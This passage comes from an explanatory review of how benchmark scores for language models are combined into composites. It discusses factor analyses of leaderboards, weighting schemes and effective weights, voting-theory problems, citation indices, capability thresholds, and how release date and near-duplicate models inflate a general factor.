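Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compiled a larger table of scores for 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks. They averaged each score over three versions of the prompt and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade the longer answers.

Maimon and colleagues used principal axis factoring because it leaves out the variance specific to each task. That variance can let one unusual task dominate a principal component. When they tried principal component analysis on the same table, several components depended mostly on a single task.

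Their main analysis produced eight factors. Two language models proposed names for them after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

| Factor | Examples of tasks, with loadings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Recognising paraphrases (0.85), judging film reviews (0.83) |
| Fine-grained entailment and bias | Whether a sentence answers a question (0.92), social bias (0.73) |
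| Reading and summarising documents | Questions in a conversation about a text (0.88), news summaries (0.86) |
| Truthful instruction following | Free-form answers that avoid false claims |
| Specialised knowledge | Yes/no questions (0.84), medical exams (0.80) |
| Social and ethical judgement | Toxic comments (0.38), exams in many subjects (0.33) |
| Faithfulness and numerical precision | Summaries of long texts (0.78), maths problems (0.49) |
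| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA science questions (0.68), artificial reasoning puzzles (0.42) |

Some of these factors are much better defined than others. Eight tasks load at 0.79 or more on the factor for reading and summarising documents. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is only 0.38, so that factor explains 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it. The factors' names are also debatable, since the task with the highest loading on specialised knowledge consists of ordinary yes/no questions.

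Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors by applying the Kaiser criterion (eigenvalues above 1) and requiring the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. The Kaiser criterion is too lenient for a table of this size. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would be above 1 by chance, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9. Parallel analysis might well have kept fewer factors.

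The eight factors were nevertheless fairly stable. The researchers compared solutions by the angle between them, where 0° means both describe the same factors and 90° means they are unrelated. When they removed a random 30% of the models in each of five runs, the angles stayed below 14°. Removing one task at a time changed the solution by at most 2.4°. Chance patterns would probably have shifted more, although each reduced table still contained most of the original data. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant.

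None of this rules out a general factor. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated, so their result shows that the tasks form groups but not how much the groups have in common.

The researchers also compared their skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average of the principal components. But averaging is a poor way to use principal components, since it can give a tiny component as much weight as the first. A plain average of the task scores correlated at 0.86, higher than either. The eight skill scores therefore did not improve on a single score for predicting overall preference.

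The factors may still help in choosing a model for a particular use. For example, two models had almost equal Arena ratings (1322 and 1316) but very different skill profiles. The factors could also predict a model's scores on all the tasks from its results on 12 of them. When the researchers left out each of 20 models in turn to test this, the mean squared error was about 0.10.

When Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 older models and applied them to the newest ones, the error was 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the older models. They conclude that newer models' levels of the same skills have changed, and that the models have not acquired new skills. But a factor structure that has begun to change would explain the larger error at least as easily.

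### Six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard

The comparison of factor structures by Hardy and colleagues covered 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, submitted up to March 2025, and six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.
- MATH Level 5 contains difficult school mathematics.
- BBH is a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.
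- MuSR requires a model to reason from several pieces of information without strict logical rules.
- IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

The researchers also tested a sixth, hierarchical structure, where a general factor influences the benchmark factors, which in turn influence the answers.

The bifactor model fitted significantly better than the single-factor model in every random set of questions, but with thousands of language models even a tiny improvement is statistically significant.

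Adding benchmark factors to the single factor improved predictions of held-out answers. Averaged over the random sets, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.90 with the single-factor model to 0.95 with the bifactor model, and the average absolute error fell from 0.23 to 0.21.

Uncorrelated benchmark factors without a general factor also reached 0.95, even though this structure had by far the worst fit to the correlations. Knowing how a model does on maths is enough to predict its answer to a maths question, and knowing how maths relates to the other benchmarks adds little. The real but modest improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore comes from information about individual benchmarks that a single score leaves out.

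When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks at random, the bifactor model kept part of its advantage:

| Fit index | Single factor | Bifactor, real benchmarks | Bifactor, shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.760 | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

These figures are averages from a regression over all the random sets, so they differ slightly from the medians given earlier. The shuffled model achieves 0.037 of the 0.083 improvement in CFI (45%), a third of the improvement in SRMR, and only a tenth of the improvement in RMSEA. The RMSEA is the most relevant of the three here because it penalises extra parameters. The real benchmarks thus contain information that random groups do not, although a high CFI for the bifactor model partly reflects its flexibility.

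### How instruction tuning affects the factors

Hardy and colleagues next asked which features of a model predict its value on each factor. The effects below are on each factor's own scale. The reliability column shows how consistently they measured each factor in held-out data (1 is perfect).

| Factor | Reliability | Effect of ten times more parameters | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
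| General | 0.85 | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | −0.08 | 1.82 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.29 | 0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Size has a large effect on the general factor and a smaller one on the MMLU-Pro factor, which suggests that larger models gain more knowledge than their general improvement explains. Size has little effect on the other benchmark factors.

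Instruction tuning, by contrast, greatly raises the IFEval factor and slightly raises the MATH factor, but lowers the MuSR and GPQA factors. A lower MuSR factor means that a model does worse on MuSR than its general ability would predict.

The bifactor formula shows how a single score can hide this. Suppose an untuned model has a 50% chance of answering a typical question on each benchmark, and all the discriminations are 1. Instruction tuning changes the IFEval exponent by −0.22 + 1.82 = 1.60, which raises the chance of success to 83%. It changes the MuSR exponent by −0.22 − 1.03 = −1.25, which lowers the chance to 22%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the chance falls only from 50% to 46%, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that tuning had made little difference.

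The evidence for the gain is much stronger than the evidence for the losses. Hardy and colleagues calculated how stable each effect was across their random sets of questions. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the IFEval effect of 1.82 and about 1.1 for the MuSR effect of −1.03, so the size of the MuSR loss depended heavily on which questions were in the set.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training. The row for instruction tuning covers models with a chat template, a standard format for marking the turns of a conversation. A separate category contains chat models trained on human preferences. After adjustment for the template, the chat models' IFEval factor is almost the same as that of models without any such training (−0.84 and −0.86, relative to the same reference group). Using the right conversation format may therefore explain part of the improvement.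 The data are observational, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the effects as causal.

Another result supports a trade-off between IFEval and MuSR. The structures tended to predict a stronger association between questions from these two benchmarks than the data showed, as one would expect if some training practices help with one and harm the other.

### A strong general factor with real specific factors

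A general factor and separate capabilities can exist together, and the leaderboard data contain evidence of both. Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in benchmark scores according to its source. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%. Adding up the remaining entries in their results gives 27% for differences between groups of models that hold across benchmarks and 15% for differences that vary from one benchmark to another. Another 15% was unexplained. (The groups are based on architecture, contributor and type of training.)

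The difficulty of a benchmark doesn't affect how models rank on it. Of the variance that does affect rankings, slightly less than half is consistent across benchmarks (27 points, against 30 for the other two sources). In an average of six benchmarks, the inconsistent part shrinks to about 30/6 = 5 points, so the consistent part makes up about 27/32, or 85%. This supports using the average to rank models. But averaging also removes most of the differences between benchmarks, so the average is a poor measure of individual strengths.

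Defenders of a single score can therefore accept the bifactor model. Its general factor is easier to measure than any of the specific ones, and four of the six specific factors have reliabilities below 0.3. The small sets of questions probably lower these figures, so the full benchmarks may be more reliable. The model may also exaggerate the general factor. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models are known to do this with human test data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so with language models.

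Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average keeps them in mostly the same order. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.86. Another measure, Kendall's τ, is 0.66, which means about 83% of pairs of models keep the same order. Around 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there.

Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stays there when models are ranked by the general factor instead. By contrast, 64% of the models in the bottom 1% remain there. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise and to features of the leaderboard other than general capability.

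This may be because the leading models' scores are so close that small differences can reorder them. The analysis behind the general-factor scores also takes account of each model's size, type of training and contributor, which tends to pull its score towards the typical score for similar models. That alone could make an exceptional model lose its place.

Specific abilities could matter too. A model may top the leaderboard because it is unusually good at following instructions, but a ranking by the general factor leaves out that specific strength. Whether the model should keep its original rank depends on how much instruction following ought to count.

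## The case that a composite is a choice of weights

The first two groups disagree about how many dimensions a set of metrics measures. A third group thinks this is the wrong question for many composites. Someone chose the metrics and weights to suit a purpose, and the composite shows how well each unit does by that person's standard. Correlations can't show whether the standard is good.

### Reflective and formative scores

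A reflective score measures a common cause of its metrics. A pupil's skill at arithmetic affects every answer on an arithmetic test, so the answers should correlate, and factor analysis can check whether they do. A formative score has no such common cause, because its metrics define it.

Suppose a company wants a language model for customer service and scores the candidates on accuracy, speed and price. The company would care about all three even if they were uncorrelated, so a factor analysis that found three factors would be no reason to abandon the composite. A high correlation would be more of a concern, because the composite might then count the same advantage twice.

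Removing one question from an arithmetic test makes it slightly less reliable, but it still measures arithmetic, whereas removing price from the company's composite would change what the composite measures.

Factor analysis therefore can't validate a formative score. A good fit to one factor shows that the metrics are correlated, but not that they are the right metrics or have the right weights. The OECD handbook recommends studying the correlations among indicators before combining them, but leaves the distinction between "effect and cause indicators" (its terms for reflective and formative ones) to a future edition.

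The same benchmark scores can go into a reflective or a formative composite. The Epoch Capabilities Index is reflective in form, since it is built on the assumption that one capability determines a model's expected score on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is closer to a formative score. The firm chose to count AA-Briefcase three times as much as GDP.pdf, and no correlation could show that ratio to be wrong.

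Critics doubt that a formative score measures anything. The management researcher Jeffrey Edwards calls formative measurement a fallacy. He argues that metrics only record things and can't cause the property they are supposed to measure. He also argues that a composite of unlike parts is ambiguous, so researchers should study the parts separately. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox object to estimating the weights from data. Weights chosen to best predict one outcome will differ from those chosen to predict another, so two studies may use the same name for different composites.

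These objections are serious for a scientist who wants to use the score to explain something. They matter less to the company choosing a model, which needs a rule for deciding and can accept that the rule isn't a measurement.

### How weights affect a ranking

Suppose one model scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0.50 on speed, and another scores 0.80 and 0.75. With equal weights, the first model gets 0.725 and the second 0.775. If accuracy has 70% of the weight and speed 30%, the first gets 0.815 and the second 0.785, so the ranking reverses. The two models tie when accuracy has 62.5% of the weight, and whether it should have more or less than that depends on what the user needs.

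Changing the weights can reverse the order of two units only if each beats the other on at least one metric. Strong positive correlations between metrics make such pairs rarer and their scores closer, so the choice of weights matters less. In Ilić and Gignac's data, language-model tests correlated at 0.73 on average. If two standardised metrics have that correlation, a composite that weights them 50/50 correlates at 0.99 with one that weights them 70/30. The correlation between the composites falls to 0.93 if the metrics are uncorrelated and to 0.82 if they correlate at −0.5.

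Two versions of a ranking can correlate very highly and still place some countries in different tiers, which would matter to a government that reads only its tier. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, tested the effect of changing its weights. With equal weights for its six categories, the ranking correlated at 0.995 with the original, and only one jurisdiction changed tier. When two categories received 30% each and the rest 10%, the correlation was still 0.957, but ten jurisdictions changed tier.

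### Why component weights reward redundancy

Using the weights of the first principal component still involves a value judgement, because it gives large weights to metrics that correlate with many of the others.

Two nearly identical tests of general knowledge might correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.3 with a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. If the weights of the first component are scaled to add up to 100%, each knowledge test gets 39% and the refusal test gets 22%. Adding a third knowledge test of the same kind cuts the refusal test's weight to 13%, although refusing harmful requests is no less important than before. Equal weights have the same fault in a milder form, since the refusal test's weight would fall from 33% to 25%.

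The OECD handbook describes a more elaborate procedure meant to correct for overlap among indicators. It groups them by their loadings on several rotated factors, builds a small composite for each group, and weights each group by its share of the explained variance. Groups with more indicators still tend to get more weight. In the handbook's example, an index of countries' technological achievement, a group made up of internet use, electricity and schooling gets 38% of the weight, while university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering, alone in its group, gets 17%.

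The weights also depend on the statistical method used to extract the factors. University enrolment gets a final weight of 0.16 when the handbook uses principal components, but 0.02 when it uses maximum likelihood, another standard method. The handbook warns that weights of this kind don't measure an indicator's theoretical importance.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) adds that such weights are hard to interpret and explain. It cites an index of product market regulation whose developers replaced component weights with a simpler and more transparent method.

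### Stated and effective weights

Choosing the weights by judgement doesn't guarantee that each metric will have the intended influence. Take two uncorrelated metrics, each with a weight of 0.5. The first has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the second 0.05. The variance of the composite is then:

0.5² × 0.20² + 0.5² × 0.05² = 0.0100 + 0.0006 = 0.0106

The first metric accounts for 94% (0.0100/0.0106) of this variance. The units differ so little on the second metric that it hardly affects their order. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the two metrics equal influence, as would standardising both metrics first.

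Psychometricians call a metric's share of the composite's variance its effective weight. When metrics correlate, each one's effective weight includes the covariance it has with the others:

effective weight = covariance of the composite with (w × the metric) / variance of the composite

Effective weights add up to 1, but they can be negative. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect, which is never negative. It is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if the metric were fixed. If the metric and the composite are linearly related, the main effect is the square of their correlation.

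Standardising metrics doesn't always give them equal influence. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. The main effect is 1/4.4 = 0.23 for publications and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.66 for each of the other two. A lecturer could fairly complain that teaching influences the ranking about three times as much as publications do, even though the formula weights them equally.

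Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published indices. The table shows two of these indices: the 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, and the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*.

| Index | Metric | Stated weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human development | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
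| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |
| Universities | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 |
| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 |

(Main effects can add up to more than 1 because correlated metrics share variance.)

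In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of life expectancy's weight but about the same main effect. The index's four metrics have an average correlation of 0.74, so they rank countries similarly, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, where the average correlation is only 0.24, the staff-to-student ratio, the main measure of teaching, has twice the weight of recruiters' opinions but less than half the main effect.

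Negative correlations can almost cancel a metric's influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight, two sevenths, to its components for sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", but the first had a main effect of about two thirds and the second had one of less than a tenth.

Developers can't always correct this by choosing better weights. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would make each metric's main effect proportional to its stated importance. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a country would have lost points for doing better on that metric.

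However, a main effect measures only one kind of importance. In a weighted mean, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between the metrics. If a developer intends a year of schooling to be worth a certain amount of income, the weights achieve that however the metrics are correlated. A metric on which every country scores the same has no effect on the ranking, but could still matter a great deal if one country's score fell. Paruolo and colleagues identify the mistake of choosing weights as measures of importance and then using them as exchange rates.

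### Benchmarks as voters

One could try to avoid exchange rates by using only each benchmark's ranking of the models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. They call benchmarks that combine rankings ordinal and those that combine numerical scores cardinal.

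A theorem from voting theory applies to ordinal benchmarks. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into an overall ranking and also meet three conditions. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the overall ranking must place that candidate higher. No single voter may always decide the result. The order of two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

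The last condition is easy to break. The OECD handbook gives an example with four countries and seven indicators, which works equally well for models and tasks:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of the models, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | M, L, K, N |
| 2 | L, K, N, M |
| 2 | K, N, M, L |

The Borda rule gives a model three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. K gets 13 points, L 12, M 11 and N 6. Removing N, which came last, reverses the order of the other three. First place is then worth two points and second place one, so M gets 8, L 7 and K 6.

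Comparing the models in pairs avoids this problem but creates another. L beats K on five of the seven tasks, M beats L on five, and K beats M on four. Each model loses to one of the others, so majority voting gives no ranking.

Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only sets that majority voting can combine into a consistent ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) draws on a condition that guarantees this, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966. The condition is most likely to hold when tasks rank models similarly, as they do when a general factor is strong.

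A plain average of raw scores avoids this problem because adding a model leaves the other models' averages unchanged. With an average of min-max scores, however, a new model that sets a record low on one task stretches that task's scale, which shrinks the differences between the other models on that task and can change their overall order.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how much model rankings differ between tasks in existing benchmarks and how sensitive the overall ranking is to trivial changes. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the overall ranking was more sensitive when the task rankings differed more. A composite is therefore most stable when its tasks rank models similarly, which is also when a single task would have given nearly the same ranking. Differences between tasks don't make a suite worse, since they may arise because it covers more of what users need, but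 they make its overall ranking depend more on choices that have little to do with the models.

### The composite citation indicator

A prominent composite of this kind in citation research comes from *Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines* (Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, 2016). The score is meant to give more credit to people who lead research than to those who are one of hundreds of co-authors. It combines six metrics with equal weights: total citations; the h-index; a version of the h-index adjusted for co-authorship (hm); and three counts of citations, to papers on which the researcher was the sole author, the sole or first author, and the sole, first or last author.

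*Analysis of Ecuador's SCOPUS scientific production during the 2001–2020 period* sets out the formula. The composite is the sum of six terms, each of the form:

log(x + 1) / log(maximum + 1)

Here x is the researcher's value on a metric and the maximum is the highest value in the comparison group, so the total runs from 0 to 6. Adding a scientist whose value on a metric exceeds the current maximum lowers everyone else's score on that metric and in effect reduces its weight.

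Ioannidis and colleagues calculated the composite for 84,116 scientists, using citations received in 2013. A factor analysis separated the metrics into two factors, one for total citations and the h-index and the other for the four authorship metrics. Someone who wanted a reflective score would have abandoned the composite or reported two scores. Ioannidis and colleagues combined the factors and described them as roughly balanced in the composite.

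The correlations don't support that description. The composite correlates at 0.92 with hm and between 0.54 and 0.89 with the other authorship metrics, but only 0.25 with h and 0.11 with total citations. Although hm and total citations have the same stated weight, squaring their correlations gives main effects of about 0.85 and 0.01 respectively.

The formula explains part of the gap. The highest citation total was 19,245. A scientist with 925 citations, enough to rank 30,000th on total citations, scores 0.69 on this metric. One with 3,933, enough for the top 1,000, scores 0.84, a gain of 0.15. Going from no citations as sole author to 31 gains at least 0.35. So a few citations to a single-author paper can outweigh thousands of citations to papers with many authors.

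The sample probably exaggerates the gap. Ioannidis and colleagues included anyone in the top 30,000 on at least one metric, so a scientist with few total citations got in only by doing well on another metric, and this kind of selection lowers correlations. Large collaborations in physics also contribute to the gap. Total citations correlated negatively with hm in physics, while the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 in the other fields.

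Only 322 of the top 1,000 scientists on the composite were also in the top 1,000 by total citations. Of the top 1,000 by total citations, 122 had no citations to any paper on which they were sole, first or last author. This is a good reason to prefer the composite for anyone who wants to reward leading authors, but it isn't evidence that total citations measure impact badly.

Ioannidis and colleagues also tested the composite against an outside standard, Nobel prizes. The composite placed 31 of the 47 Nobel laureates of 2011–2015 in its top 14,150, compared with 26 for hm, 18 for h and 15 for total citations. This is better evidence for a formative score than any factor analysis, but choosing Nobel prizes as the standard is also a value judgement. Each science prize goes to at most three people, which favours the individual credit that the composite was designed to capture. Using hm alone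 gives most of the improvement over total citations.

The choice of weights also affects whole fields. In *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*, the median researcher in clinical medicine has 141 citations and a composite of 1.42, while the median researcher in philosophy and theology has 32 citations but a composite of 1.56. Authorship customs probably explain much of this, since philosophers more often write alone. Comparing researchers within a field avoids the problem.

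Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas (2020) say in *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* that many scientists asked for updates to these scores. They released scores for whole careers up to the end of 2019 and for 2019 alone. Many universities now advertise how many of their staff appear on such lists.

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to use journal metrics such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or to decide on hiring, promotion and funding. It objects mainly to using a journal's score as a substitute for assessing the research itself, not to metrics in general.

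The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Ludo Waltman and three colleagues published in 2015, is closer to the argument about weights. Its ten principles include using numbers to support expert judgement, avoiding false precision, and measuring performance against the mission of the institution or researcher. If missions differ, no single set of weights can suit everyone. The manifesto also recommends using several indicators because a single one encourages people to game it. A composite offers some protection, but people can still concentrate on whichever of its metrics is easiest to raise.

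### Compensation and thresholds

Every weighted mean lets high scores on some indicators offset low scores on others, which is called compensation. The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have a mean of 6, although their living conditions would be very different.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the k scores and takes the kth root, reduces compensation. The first country then gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6. It also gives countries more incentive to improve their low scores. A one-point gain in one of the first country's low scores raises its composite by 19%, whereas a one-point gain in any of the second country's scores raises its composite by only 4%. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to make its dimensions less interchangeable. But a geometric mean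 still allows some compensation, and the handbook advises against both kinds of mean when a gain in one dimension, such as economic growth, can't make up for a loss in another, such as environmental quality.

The alternative to weighting the metrics is to set a separate threshold for each one. If a customer-service model must score at least 0.60 on both accuracy and speed, a model that scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0.50 on speed fails, and one that scores 0.80 and 0.75 passes, regardless of how anyone would weight the two.

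AI developers set separate thresholds for different severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has its own "High" and "Critical" levels. A model that reaches High in any one category needs safeguards against that risk before release, even if it is far below that level in the other two. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) also defines critical capability levels separately for areas such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Averaging the categories would make little sense, because being bad at biology doesn't make a model any less able to help someone attack a power grid.

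Thresholds have drawbacks too. They treat a model just below the line very differently from one just above it, and they don't rank the models that pass. The chance of wrongly failing a model also grows with the number of tests. If a model is good enough on five metrics but has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one test 23% of the time. Setting the levels requires value judgements, as setting weights does. Within each category, someone still has to combine the results of several tests to decide whether the model has reached the level.

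### The case for making the trade explicit

The strongest reply to these objections is that decision-makers have to make trade-offs anyway, and a published formula makes them visible. If the members of a hiring committee weigh teaching against publications in their heads, nobody outside the room can check how. With a formula, others can see what the institution values and argue with it. The OECD handbook similarly argues that the lack of an objective way to set weights doesn't invalidate a composite as long as the whole process is transparent.

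This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but weights alone don't show how much each metric influences the score. The 2008 university ranking published its weights, yet few readers would have guessed that recruiters' opinions had more influence than the staff-to-student ratio. Paruolo and colleagues recommend telling users each metric's actual influence and not combining dimensions that trade off strongly against each other.

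A publisher can also show which comparisons depend on the weights. For the two customer-service models, it could report that the first leads only when accuracy has more than 62.5% of the weight. A company that cares mostly about accuracy and one that needs quick replies could then reasonably choose different models from the same table.

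## Whether the general factor comes from the models sampled

Anyone who treats a composite as a measure of general ability relies on positive correlations among benchmarks, but those correlations depend on which models are sampled. Most samples mix old and new models, and small and large ones. Such a sample could show a strong general factor even if the skills behind the benchmarks were unrelated.

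### How a shared trend produces a general factor

Suppose developers release models in five yearly cohorts, and each model has a maths skill and a coding skill. Within a cohort, the two skills are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Both skills average 0 in the first cohort and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the later ones. These averages have a variance of (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8, so each skill has a variance of 8 + 1 = 9 across the whole sample. The covariance between the skills is 8, because only the averages move together. The correlation is therefore 8/9 = 0.89, and the first component captures (1 + 0.89)/2 = 94% of the variance. With five such skills, it would capture 91%.

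The mean of the two skills correlates at 0.97 with each skill across all five years, but at only 0.71 among models from a single year. Someone choosing between this year's models would learn much less from the composite than the 94% suggests.

A narrower sample of models gives a weaker general factor, even when the skills are the same. If an analyst included only the last two cohorts, their averages would have a variance of 1, the correlation would be 1/2, and the first component would capture 75% of the variance.

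Epoch AI warned that the models in its own correlations had widely spaced release dates. It thinks this spacing helps to explain the high correlations for FrontierMath and METR's time horizons, although current models do differ on both measures.

### The first component in successive periods

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied how the general factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models released in December 2025, though 58% of the cells in the table are empty. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science). The first component captured 90% of the variance, close to the 91% in the invented example with five unrelated skills.

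He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in the second period all took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and later began to specialise. The last period includes o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

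The periods contain only three to eight models, far too few to establish a rise and fall. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would typically explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance, so the 64% in the last period is very weak evidence for or against a general factor. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive.

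His better evidence comes from the two middle periods, which each have seven models and include GPQA Diamond. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between them. He argues that the fall must be real, because models released within six months of each other have almost no time trend in common. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so a trend could have inflated its figure. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and models have less room to differ as they approach full marks. The fall could also be due to chance. A share of 77% implies an average correlation of about 0.71, and the 95% interval for one such correlation among seven models runs from −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging ten pairs of benchmarks narrows that interval, but probably not by much, since all ten pairs use the same seven models.

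Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks' scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a gain on one kind of task comes at the expense of another. But removing the component would produce almost the same average without any trade-off. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If the remainders have similar variances, their average correlation has to be about −1/4.

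The pairs that stay positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that one pair tests hard reasoning and the other routine step-by-step work. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 when the periods were analysed separately.

A single model can also change the general factor. When Krakauer added models in order of release, DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4°, much more than most other models did. Two sets of weights 6.4° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and would rank models almost identically, so his description of this as a change in what general intelligence means for these systems seems too strong.

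### Adjusting for release date

A more direct test is to remove the trend. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the residuals, which measure how much better or worse a model did than expected for its date. Date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores.

In the cohort example, the residuals would be uncorrelated. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the variance. In 95% of random shuffles of a table the same size, the first component captured less than about 41%. The shared trend therefore inflates the general factor in these data but doesn't create it. This is better evidence than the comparison of periods because it uses all 19 models, though that is still a small sample.

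*One Capability or Many?* (2026) made a similar adjustment in a three-factor model. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor's scores (R² = 0.505). After the adjustment, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The paper specified in advance how large a drop would support its hypothesis. The drop was large enough when each base model counted once (24.1 points), but not when each configuration of a model counted separately (14.9 points). Adjusting for computing power as well as date gave a smaller drop of 9.3 points. An extra adjustment can shrink the drop because the paper measures the first factor's share of the variance, which rises again if the adjustment removes more variance from the other factors than from the first.

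Adjusting for date can't remove every difference of this kind. Developers often release a large and a small model on the same day, and the large one usually does better on everything.

### Copies and close relatives

The choice between base models and configurations is part of a wider problem. Factor analysis normally assumes that the units are independent, but many entries on public leaderboards are closely related. Some are fine-tunes, which are existing models given further training, and others are merges, which combine the parameters of two or more models. Hundreds of entries may derive from the same few base models.

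Near-copies of the same model make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a table has 200 rows, made up of 10 base models and 19 near-copies of each. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.5, the usual formula for 200 independent models gives a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.60. For 10 models, the interval is −0.19 to 0.86, which much better reflects the evidence in the table. Parallel analysis may also keep factors produced by chance, because the random data it uses for comparison has 200 independent rows, and therefore smaller leading eigenvalues than random data with only 10 distinct rows.

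Uneven copying can also change the correlation itself, even if the benchmarks stay the same and no model has a new profile of skills. For the four invented models in the first section, science and coding scores correlated at 0.6. If developers upload nine near-copies each of P and S, one of which did equally well on both subjects and the other equally badly, the correlation rises to 0.95. If they instead copy Q and R, which were each better at one subject, it falls to −0.43.

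Ilić and Gignac removed most of the entries in their leaderboard data as near-duplicates before the analysis, so their large general factor is less likely to come from repeated copies. Differences in the models' date or size could still contribute to it. Haznitrama and colleagues pooled 156 models to get their single factor, so the same differences could have contributed to its 75% share.

Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes quickly. A general factor estimated from one year's leaderboard may therefore describe the next year's models poorly.

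### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Model size could produce a general factor in the same way as date. If adding parameters improves several unrelated skills, those skills will correlate across a sample of small and large models.

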